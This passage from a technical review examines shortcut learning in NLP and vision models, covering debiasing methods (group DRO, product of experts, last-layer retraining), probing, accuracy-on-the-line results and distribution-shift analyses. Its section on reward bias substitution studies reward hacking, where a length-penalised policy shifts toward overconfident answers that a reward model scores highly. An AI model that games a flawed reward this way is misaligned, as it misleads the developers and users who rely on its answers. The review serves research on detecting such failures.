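At first, group DRO barely improved BERT's accuracy on its worst test group, which was 65.7% with standard training and 66.4% with group DRO. Both models had learned at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so the loss was already near zero, which left group DRO little to improve. When the researchers stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with standard training and 77.7% with group DRO. Group DRO also reduced the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 16.8 points to 3.7.

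The large improvement from Group DRO doesn't isolate the effect of the cue, because Group DRO also makes the model learn more from unusual examples, such as entailments with a negation. It might help with these even if the model had never used negation as a shortcut.

### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use a second model to absorb the cue. They first train a simple model that sees only the cue and gives the labels probabilities b. They then train the main model, with probabilities p, on the combined prediction

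p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

This method multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the cue model's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Only the main model's parameters change at this stage, and developers discard the cue model at test time.

Take a cue that points to "contradiction" and is right 90% of the time, so the cue model gives that label a probability of 0.9. The main model starts undecided, at 0.5 for each of two labels. The combined probability of "contradiction" is therefore

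(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

With cross-entropy loss, each example pushes the main model towards the correct label by 1 minus the combined probability of that label.

| Correct label | Share of examples with the cue | Push per example, standard training | Push per example, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No contradiction | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

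In standard training, the net push towards "contradiction" is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the model learns the cue. With the product, the net push is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so training no longer pushes the main model to learn the cue.

Suppose the main model has learned to use the meaning and gives "no contradiction" a probability of 0.8. The combined prediction favours "contradiction" by 0.18 to 0.08, or 9 to 4, as in the worked example at the start. Without the cue model, the main model predicts "no contradiction".

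The product of experts assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues tested the method both when this assumption held and when it didn't, by adding a token to MNLI hypotheses. In the simple version, the token named the correct label 80% of the time in training and was random in the test set. A standard model scored 69.4%, the product of experts 76.3%, and a model trained with random tokens 78.9%. The product of experts therefore recovered 6.9 of the 9.5 percentage points lost to the cue.

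In another version, a second token marked the examples where the first was random. The product then over-corrected. On these examples, the main model gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, when a model unaffected by that token would give 33%. It had learned to offset the cue model's misleading predictions, and kept doing so after the cue model was removed. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the cue model on each input raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%. Ko and colleagues needed the same refinement to correct for answer position.

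A simpler alternative weights each example by 1 − b, where b is the probability the cue model gives the correct label. This failed when the added token usually ruled out one label without indicating the correct one. The cue model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal.

### Gains and costs

The next table gives accuracy before and after each intervention on natural cues. The last row gives F1 instead, and its harder test adds to each passage a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

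| Intervention | Ordinary test | Test where the cue often misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual data, BERT | SNLI: 77.8 → 73.5 | Revised pairs: 55.4 → 67.1 |
| Group DRO, BERT | MNLI: 82.8 → 81.4 | Worst group: 66.0 → 77.7 |
| Weights of 1 − b, BERT | MNLI: 84.2 → 83.5 | HANS: 62.4 → 69.2 |
| Product of experts, BERT | MNLI: 84.2 → 83.0 | HANS: 62.4 → 67.9 |
| Product of experts, BiDAF | SQuAD: 80.6 → 78.6 | Added sentence: 42.5 → 47.2 |

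Each intervention raised scores on the harder test by 5 to 12 points and lowered scores on the ordinary test by 1 to 4 points. Some loss is unavoidable when the cue carries information that the model can't get elsewhere, as in the worked example.

Other drops in accuracy come from the method itself. The product of experts reduces the influence of every example the cue model gets right, which effectively shrinks the training set, as Clark and colleagues point out. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) adds the ordinary training loss back in, which recovers some in-distribution accuracy but makes the out-of-distribution gain smaller.

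Du and colleagues call the gains on HANS disappointing because debiased versions of BERT-base stayed below 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Later work has only slightly exceeded 70%. The results in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) average about 73%, compared with 63% for ordinary BERT.

| HANS pairs | BERT | With bias experts |
|---|---|---|
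| Entailed, average of the three heuristics | 99.4% | 93.5% |
| Not entailed, lexical overlap | 52.4% | 83.7% |
| Not entailed, subsequence | 10.0% | 26.4% |
| Not entailed, constituent | 17.8% | 45.2% |

The model lost 6 points on the first row and gained an average of 25 on the last three. Answering "entailment" less often would also raise the last three scores, but doing so at random would lower the first by at least as much. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a similar result, with a loss of 8 points on entailed pairs and a gain of 23 on the rest.

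Small differences between methods on HANS mean little, since copies of the same BERT model can differ by tens of points on a single type of sentence pair. The choice of pre-trained model may matter more than the method. Du and colleagues cite a result in which RoBERTa-base with standard fine-tuning beat debiased BERT-base on HANS.

The model may score 26.4% on subsequence pairs either because it still relies on overlap or because it cannot work out the grammar without that cue. Telling these apart requires looking at what the network has learned.

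### Learned but outweighed

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs whose backgrounds had been replaced. They varied how often the background matched the type of bird, then tested the networks on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

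| Matching backgrounds in training | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row could have fitted its training data using the background alone, yet it recognised birds almost as well as the network in the first row. It had learned the robust feature but gave the background more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background, much as the log odds add in the worked example.

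These networks had been pre-trained on a large image collection and may have learned about birds there. The researchers therefore repeated the test without pre-training, on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the networks got every image wrong in the worst group, where the two parts disagreed. A linear classifier fitted to the networks' internal features could still identify the lower picture accurately when it was another digit or a piece of clothing.

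It could not do so reliably for cars and trucks. Even there, accuracy came close to the best achievable once the digit did not match the class in 1% of the training images. A network can therefore fail to learn the robust feature, but in these experiments that happened only when the cue was perfectly predictive and much simpler than the robust feature.

This suggests that developers can repair the network with little compute by freezing it and retraining only its last layer on a small set of examples in which the cue doesn't predict the label. Kirichenko and colleagues report that this matches or beats leading methods on standard benchmarks and also performs well on text. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained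 model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Some of the clearest evidence for language models comes from an intervention that does not change the model. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make a copy of each input for every value of the cue and average the model's predictions over the copies. In one task, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the cue is a user's stated opinion of it. In the other, the model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue is the person's gender.

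They fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on data where the cue was strongly correlated with the label, then reversed the correlation in the test data. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model and input | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with the cue, original input | 0.06 | 0.27 |
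| Fine-tuned with the cue, average over copies | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data, original input | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Not fine-tuned, original input | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Not fine-tuned, average over copies | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The first two rows describe the same models with the same parameters, so the models could already judge the content, but their reliance on the cue had hidden this ability. These models had learned to predict the whole text as well as the label. For models fine-tuned to predict only the label, averaging reached 0.68 on maths and balanced training reached 0.79, so the cue had probably also kept them from learning some of the task.

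Averaging a model's predictions over copies of an input that differ only in the cue preserves the ranking of examples but distorts the probabilities. Suppose the content of an input gives log odds of 1, or a probability of 73%, and a cue with two values adds or subtracts ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The model then gives the two copies probabilities of 98% and 13%, which average 55% instead of 73%. Someone must also know the cue and be able to edit it without changing anything else, which is easy for an opinion at the end of a prompt but much harder for word overlap.

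### Encoded and used

If debiasing works by changing how much weight a network gives a cue, the network may still represent the cue. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* by training small classifiers, called probes, to detect cues from a network's internal activity. One such cue was whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

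They scored each probe by compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the yes-or-no answers without the network's activity, divided by the number needed with it. If 1,000 answers take 250 bits instead of 1,000, compression is 4. For word overlap in MNLI, compression was 1.9 in pre-trained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 in eight debiased models. The debiased models therefore represented the cue more clearly than ordinarily fine-tuned BERT, even though they depended on it less. On HANS pairs where overlap misleads, they got 53% to 75% correct, compared with 39% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

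Strengthening one of the debiasing methods made the cue even easier to detect. Across datasets and cues, compression rose with robustness in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison covered only six to eight models, and two of the correlations were below 0.4. On SNLI, two debiased models encoded overlap less clearly than ordinary BERT but did better on HANS, so a model can improve on HANS without encoding the cue more clearly.

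Mendelson and Belinkov don't think the extra encoding is necessarily harmful. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that a model needs information about word overlap to avoid being misled by it.

Premise 2 therefore needs a narrower reading. Saying that a model relies on a cue should mean that changing the cue changes the model's answers. Detecting the cue inside the network with a probe isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut, because the cue is present in debiased models too. Reliance on a cue also doesn't imply that the robust feature is missing, since the network often contains both.

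Probing may be more informative if it compares the cue with the label. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two language models with about a billion parameters each and fitted one linear probe for the correct label and another for the cue. The paper measures the absolute cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. In one test, capitalisation was planted as a cue for sentiment. Raising the share of training examples that fit this pattern from 0% to 99% cut the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on texts without the cue from 93.2% to 49.0%. In the deeper layers, the cosine rose as robustness fell. Part of that rise may come from the data itself, because at 99% the label and the cue are almost the same variable.

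Singh then penalised the overlap between the two directions during training. This substantially improved robustness for capitalisation and for word overlap in MNLI, but it helped little with a planted speaker prefix, because the directions for that cue were already nearly perpendicular and the penalty had almost nothing to reduce. Evidently, a model can represent a cue separately from the label and still be misled by it.

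### When another cue takes over

Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when developers correct a reward model's preference for length. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer questions right on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

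The penalty therefore caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain it as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, another feature that the reward model scores highly. A simpler possibility is that phrases such as "I'm not certain" add length, so a model penalised for length will drop them whether or not the reward model rewards confidence. Training with the length penalty but without the reward model would help distinguish these explanations.

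The usual checks would miss the problem under either explanation. Developers typically test a correction on a fixed set of answers, and if they also estimated it on those answers, the length bias there disappears by construction. After training, the model writes different answers, and on these the corrected reward may depend on length again or on another cue. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution of one cue for another and an overcorrection can all produce identical scores on the fixed set, so even an evaluator who knows the true quality of every answer can't distinguish them from those scores. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to do so. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

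Removing every cue at once, without having to identify them, would prevent a model from replacing one cue with another. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the legitimate features can be recovered in an idealised setting where several raters each score answers by a weighted sum of hidden features. The proof requires that every rater care about all the legitimate features and that no cue influence every rater. If all the raters prefer longer answers, their ratings can't be used to distinguish length from a legitimate feature.

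## How much of the failure shortcuts explain

A natural distribution shift, such as a move from encyclopedia articles to product reviews, changes shortcut cues, vocabulary and question types together. Any of these changes can lower a model's accuracy, so a large drop is weak evidence of a shortcut until someone measures how much each change contributed.

### Dividing the loss

Accuracy on a test set is the average of the accuracies on its parts, weighted by their size:

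A = Σ q_g · a_g

Here q_g is the share of test examples in group g, and a_g is the model's accuracy on that group. Suppose following the cue gives the right label for 90% of examples in the training distribution (cue-agreeing) and the wrong label for the other 10% (cue-conflicting). If a model scores 95% on the first group and 45% on the second, its in-distribution accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

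If the two groups are equally common in new data and the model does as well on each as before, its accuracy will be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%. Suppose it actually scores 60%, down from 90%. The changed frequency of the cue accounts for at most 20 of the 30 points lost.

The figure is a maximum because cue-conflicting examples may be harder for other reasons. A contradiction without a negation word, for instance, may require a subtler inference. Suppose a second model that cannot detect the cue scores 90% on the cue-agreeing examples and 70% on the others. Its accuracy would still fall from 88% to 80% on the new data. By this comparison, harder examples account for 8 of the 20 points lost, and reliance on the cue accounts for the other 12.

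The remaining 10 points come from lower accuracy within the groups. If accuracy falls by 10 points in both groups, to 85% and 35%, the cause is probably a general one, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. If it stays at 95% for cue-agreeing examples but falls to 25% for cue-conflicting ones, the model may be processing the new text less well and relying more on the cue, in which case the shortcut and the unfamiliar text would be joint causes. The 20-point limit therefore covers only the change in the cue's frequency, and researchers need to measure accuracy in each group of the new data to explain the rest.

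### Question answering on new sources

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, applied this kind of calculation to a natural shift. They built four new test sets for SQuAD from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They used nearly the same instructions and interface as SQuAD's creators and matched passage lengths, so the main difference between the sets was the source of the text. They tested more than 100 models and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

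| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia set | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

On average, the models lost 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the same three sources, so the new questions were still answerable, and most of the models' loss comes from a weakness that people do not have.

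To look for the cause of the drop in F1 on the new test sets, Miller and colleagues sorted the questions by type of answer, such as a person, a place or a number. They measured each model's F1 score for each type on SQuAD and reweighted these scores by how common the types were in the new sets. The change in answer types predicted a loss of only 2 to 3 points on Reddit. When they instead grouped questions by how much their grammar differed from that of the sentence containing the answer, the predicted loss was 1.9 points. Grouping by the reasoning required or by passage length predicted almost none of the loss.

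None of these groupings directly tests a shortcut. The grammatical one comes closest, since a model could look for a sentence built like the question instead of working out what the question means. The results rule out some simple explanations for the 14 points but do not measure how much shortcuts contribute. Measuring that would require sorting the questions by whether a known shortcut gives the right answer.

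### Known shortcuts in question answering

Štefánik and colleagues sorted SQuAD's validation questions in this way. They surveyed seven shortcuts from earlier research and kept the five that had a significant effect on most of their models:

- **Question-word distance:** the answer is close to words from the question.
- **Answer length:** the answer has a typical number of words.
- **Entity match:** the answer is the first entity of the right type, such as the first person named when the question begins with "who".
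- **Keyword match:** the question and the answer share rare words.
- **Shared words:** the answer contains words from the question.

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) measured a model's reliance on each shortcut by comparing its accuracy on questions the shortcut solves with its accuracy on questions the shortcut does not solve. Reliance is the relative drop between the two, so a fall from 90% to 81% would count as 10%. The paper found that models trained on other datasets relied on these shortcuts about as much as the model trained on SQuAD did.

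The first column of numbers below compares two rankings of ten models trained on SQuAD, one by these drops and one by score on each dataset. The second gives the average drop for RoBERTa-Large after training on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking, when used as a test | Average drop, when used for training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79% |
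| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22% |

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between the two rankings, based on how many pairs of models they put in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so, ignoring ties, a τ of 0.81 means about 4 pairs are in opposite orders, 0.70 means about 7, and 0.09 means about 20. The best OOD datasets are therefore only slightly better than an ordinary in-distribution test at revealing which models rely on shortcuts.

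The choice of dataset can change which model looks most robust. Štefánik and colleagues ranked T5-Large first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the model least reliant on shortcuts.

Shortcuts that also work on the new data can hide a model's reliance on them, but they do not explain which datasets are poor tests. Training on TriviaQA made models rely heavily on SQuAD's shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking the models. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting is a better explanation. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions' passages contain references, so these datasets may mainly test how well a model handles such features.

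Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model could lose when the five shortcuts fail. BERT-base, which relied on the shortcuts most among the ten models, gave exactly the right answer to 81.0% of SQuAD questions, 45.9% of NaturalQuestions and 19.4% of SearchQA. Its largest drop for a single shortcut, answer length, was 16.8%. If that shortcut failed on every question in a new dataset, BERT would lose about 14 points at most. If all five failed on every question and their effects multiplied, it would lose about 26. It actually lost 35 points on NaturalQuestions and 62 on SearchQA, so the shortcuts would leave at least 9 and 36 points unexplained.

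This estimate could be too low, because the published drops are conservative and BERT may use other shortcuts or rely on these more when the text is unfamiliar. It could also be too high, because the shortcuts do not fail on every new question, and the questions they cannot solve may be harder for other reasons. For example, an unusually long answer is harder to reproduce exactly. Even so, these five shortcuts probably explain only part of the loss.

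### Other causes of failure

Models may also fail because their training data do not cover the new content, rather than because they rely on shortcuts. In a sample of 192 questions from each source, about 20% of Reddit and Amazon questions required world knowledge to match their wording to the passage, compared with 8% for SQuAD. If coverage is the problem, more varied training data should help. Miller, Krauth and colleagues tested models trained on SQuAD and five other datasets. The best, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD, but many of the others were hardly more robust. Missing coverage may explain some of the loss, but varied data can also weaken the cues that shortcuts rely on, so Delphi's result does not separate the two causes.

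Labelling conventions may also change between datasets. In named-entity recognition, where a model marks names in a text, news datasets label people and places while biomedical ones label chemicals and symptoms, as Yang and colleagues note in their survey. A model trained on news has not learned the biomedical labels, whatever features it uses.

Datasets for the same task can also differ in what counts as a correct answer. Human F1 scores on NewsQA and SQuAD differ by 10 points, so a model's drop in score between them may partly reflect this difference. Exact-match scores are especially sensitive to it because one extra word makes an answer wrong. On the *New York Times* questions, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 but 40 points of exact match, so many of the answers marked wrong must have overlapped with the right ones.

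Another cause is underspecification, where the training data and objective do not determine which of several equally accurate models training will produce. For example, the 100 copies of BERT differed by up to 66 points on one type of HANS sentence. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports another example in Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in images of tissue. The test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on them.

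Underspecification, where several rules fit the training data equally well, is compatible with the shortcut account. Some of those rules are shortcuts, and small random differences in training determine which rule a network learns.

Fine-tuning may also damage useful features that a model learned in pre-training. Miller, Taori and colleagues cite concurrent research in which pre-trained models became more accurate during fine-tuning but lost "effective robustness", the amount by which their OOD accuracy exceeds what their in-distribution accuracy predicts. This could happen because the models pick up cues or because fine-tuning overwrites features needed only for the OOD data. Retraining the last layer on examples where the cue does not predict the label can help distinguish the two. If accuracy recovers, the model still had the useful features.

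### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. They trained thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's in-distribution accuracy against its OOD accuracy. In many cases the points fell close to a straight line. If networks improve their training accuracy by exploiting shortcuts, one might instead expect the most accurate ones to do worst out of distribution.

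They first rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so moving from 90% to 95% counts about as much as moving from 50% to 64%. The R² values in the table measure how well a line fitted the rescaled points, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
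| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a new collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other camera locations, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Other camera locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

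On CIFAR-10, training a model for longer or on more data from the same source raised its out-of-distribution accuracy only about as much as the linear trend predicted from its in-distribution accuracy. The SQuAD study found a similar pattern in text. Models that scored one F1 point higher on SQuAD scored about 1.0 points higher on the *New York Times*, 1.2 on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon.

A simple mathematical model produces such a line without any shortcut. Suppose the features of each class follow a normal distribution with mean μy, where y is +1 or −1, and standard deviation σ. In the new data, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ times the label and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The factor α changes the strength of the original signal, while Δ is a random direction that does not depend on the classifier. For linear classifiers with many features, Miller and colleagues prove that

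Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 95% falls to about 88%. The random direction hardly matters because, in a space with many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. The assumption that the direction is random fails when the new data change the features the models rely on, as in a shortcut failure. According to the paper, the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary chooses Δ with knowledge of the models.

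### Does the line count against shortcuts?

A line describes how models differ from one another, while the shortcut account is about why each model loses accuracy. Both can be true if the models rely on the same cue but differ in how well they use the rest of the input. The table shows four made-up models. The cue agrees with the correct label in 90% of examples in the training distribution and in half of the new data.

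| Model | Cue-agreeing | Cue-conflicting | In-distribution | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 97% | 57% | 93% | 77% |
| C | 98% | 68% | 95% | 83% |
| D | 99% | 20% | 91.1% | 59.5% |

Accuracy rises from A to C in both distributions, even though the whole loss in each row comes from the larger share of cue-conflicting examples. Model D, which relies more on the cue than A does, gains 1.1 points in distribution and loses 10.5 on the new data. A close fit to a rising line is therefore evidence that models like D are rare among those tested, but not that the loss is unrelated to cues.

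Models with higher SQuAD scores still tend to do better on a test designed to exploit shortcuts, in which the passage contains an added sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The fit is looser, with an R² of 0.73, compared with 0.89 to 0.97 for the three new sources of text.

Miller, Taori and colleagues also tested whether training on CIFAR-10 causes the drop in accuracy on its newer versions. They took networks trained on ImageNet, which includes the CIFAR-10 classes, and tested them on the original and new images without any training on CIFAR-10. If the drop came entirely from learning patterns peculiar to the original CIFAR-10, these networks should have done equally well on both. Their accuracy still dropped, but by less than usual. Bias from training therefore explains part of the drop, and the rest suggests that the new images are harder for current methods, although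 people do about equally well on both. The test measures the effect of everything peculiar to the original training set, so shortcuts account for some unknown part of that effect.

### Where the line breaks

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) also used the tumour images in Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten trained networks, froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer for 1 to 10 passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer retraining slightly raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on images from a hospital not included in the training data.

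They then trained last layers in groups of 24, penalizing the layers in each group for relying on the same features as each other. These layers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed more clearly that accuracy at the new hospital rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point, then fell. The rest of the network was frozen, so the fall must come from how the last layers weighted its features, not from damage to the features themselves. The shortcut account predicts this.

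Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed this inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy because of how they chose models. Comparing only models trained for the same number of passes, and plotting all ten networks together, hid the pattern. Developers who pick the version with the highest in-distribution accuracy may likewise discard the most robust one. Four of five further datasets, including the photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, also showed the inverse relation to some extent. In a review of published results, Teney and colleagues found the same pattern on three NLI benchmarks with severe shifts. Question-answering tests by the same researchers, with milder shifts, showed a positive relation.

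An inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can have causes other than shortcuts. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh et al., 2022) tracked individual images and found some that better models were more likely to get wrong. On a test set of 1,000 such images, accuracy fell by nearly 20% as CIFAR-10 accuracy rose by 20%. Ambiguity explains some such cases. In one ImageNet photograph labelled "Dalmatian", only the more accurate models detected a soccer ball, which made them less likely to predict the label. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the relation negative.

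Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a distribution shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line, so they conclude that these datasets probably do not contain the harmful changes in cues they are meant to test. They recommend looking for natural events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

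Researchers can use this defence to reject a benchmark as a test of shortcuts if the link between cue and label does not change harmfully in it (premise 3). But they cannot then blame shortcuts for the accuracy that models lose on that benchmark. The made-up models A to C also show that a line can appear even when the link does change harmfully, if the models tested do not differ enough in how much they rely on the cue.

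A benchmark's average may also hide shifts that make more accurate models do worse on some examples. Suppose that a 1-point gain in in-distribution accuracy raises accuracy by 1 point on 80% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) examples and lowers it by 1 point on the other 20%. Overall OOD accuracy then rises by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, so a plot of OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy still slopes upward. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method they developed, OODSelect, to find subsets of widely used benchmarks in which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the OOD examples.

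On one benchmark of chest X-rays, models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, according to *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a summary from MIT EECS, the lead researchers' department. The researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, so that merely difficult cases would not be mistaken for shortcut failures. Because OODSelect searches for examples on which better models do worse, it would probably find a few by chance in any large dataset. Better evidence of a real effect is the size of the subsets and the fact that their members have something in common.

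### Preference and dependence

Even when a cue clearly affects a model, the test used to measure the effect can exaggerate the cue's importance. For example, researchers disagree about whether image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture or by shape. One test measures which cue determines the prediction when the two conflict, by showing a network the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin and recording which animal it predicts. Another measures how much the network depends on a cue, by removing or distorting that cue and recording how much accuracy falls.

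Suppose two networks each choose between two classes, and their log odds for the correct class are the sum of a texture contribution and a shape contribution. Texture contributes 3 in both networks. Shape contributes 2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If these log odds are accurate, the networks behave as follows.

| | Choice when texture and shape conflict | Accuracy without texture | Accuracy without shape |
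|---|---|---|---|
| First network | Texture | 88% | 95% |
| Second network | Texture | 52% | 95% |

Two networks can both prefer texture in every image of a conflict test, even if one still classifies well without texture and the other does little better than guessing. Removing the texture exposes this difference, but blurred or scrambled images are unfamiliar to a network, and that alone can lower its accuracy.

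Natural shifts seldom reverse a cue in every example, so the accuracy lost to a shortcut depends on how much more often the cue fails in the new data. On the lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, BERT scored 95% when following the cue gave the right answer and 16% when it gave the wrong one, a difference of 79 points. In a dataset made up only of these two kinds of pairs, raising the share where the cue is wrong from 1% to 3% would lower BERT's accuracy by 0.02 × 79 ≈ 1.6 points. Raising it from 1% to 21% would lower accuracy by about 16 points.

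## Whether larger models still rely on these cues

Most of the models in these experiments are small by current standards. BERT-base, for example, has 110 million parameters, and researchers usually fine-tuned it on a single dataset. One objection is that larger models no longer rely on shortcuts, because they are trained on far more text and work from instructions.

### Size, pre-training and a few hundred counterexamples

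*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared models on two tasks. The first was NLI, with MNLI for training and HANS as the challenge set. The second was judging whether two questions mean the same thing, with Quora Question Pairs (QQP) for training and PAWS as the challenge set. Questions made of the same words usually have the same meaning in QQP but often don't in PAWS, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". The table gives the models' accuracy.

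| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pre-training and size helped a lot on HANS and hardly at all on PAWS.

The gain on HANS depended on a few training examples. MNLI has 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, fewer than 2 in every 1,000 examples. (An earlier count, presumably by a stricter rule, was 261.) Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4%, most pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing as many examples at random made no difference. So pre-training helps a model learn from the few examples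 that contradict the cue, but doesn't protect the model from the cue without them.

To do well on PAWS, models seem to need more counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut than the 247 in QQP. Models fine-tuned directly on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy, while on PAWS they needed nearly 12,000 examples to reach about 90%.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured models' reliance on word overlap with the HEUR score, which is accuracy on pairs where the cue gives the right answer minus accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong one. A model that only checks for shared words scores 100. The next table gives their results on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

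| Model | Passes through MNLI | MNLI accuracy | Cue-agreeing | Cue-conflicting | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
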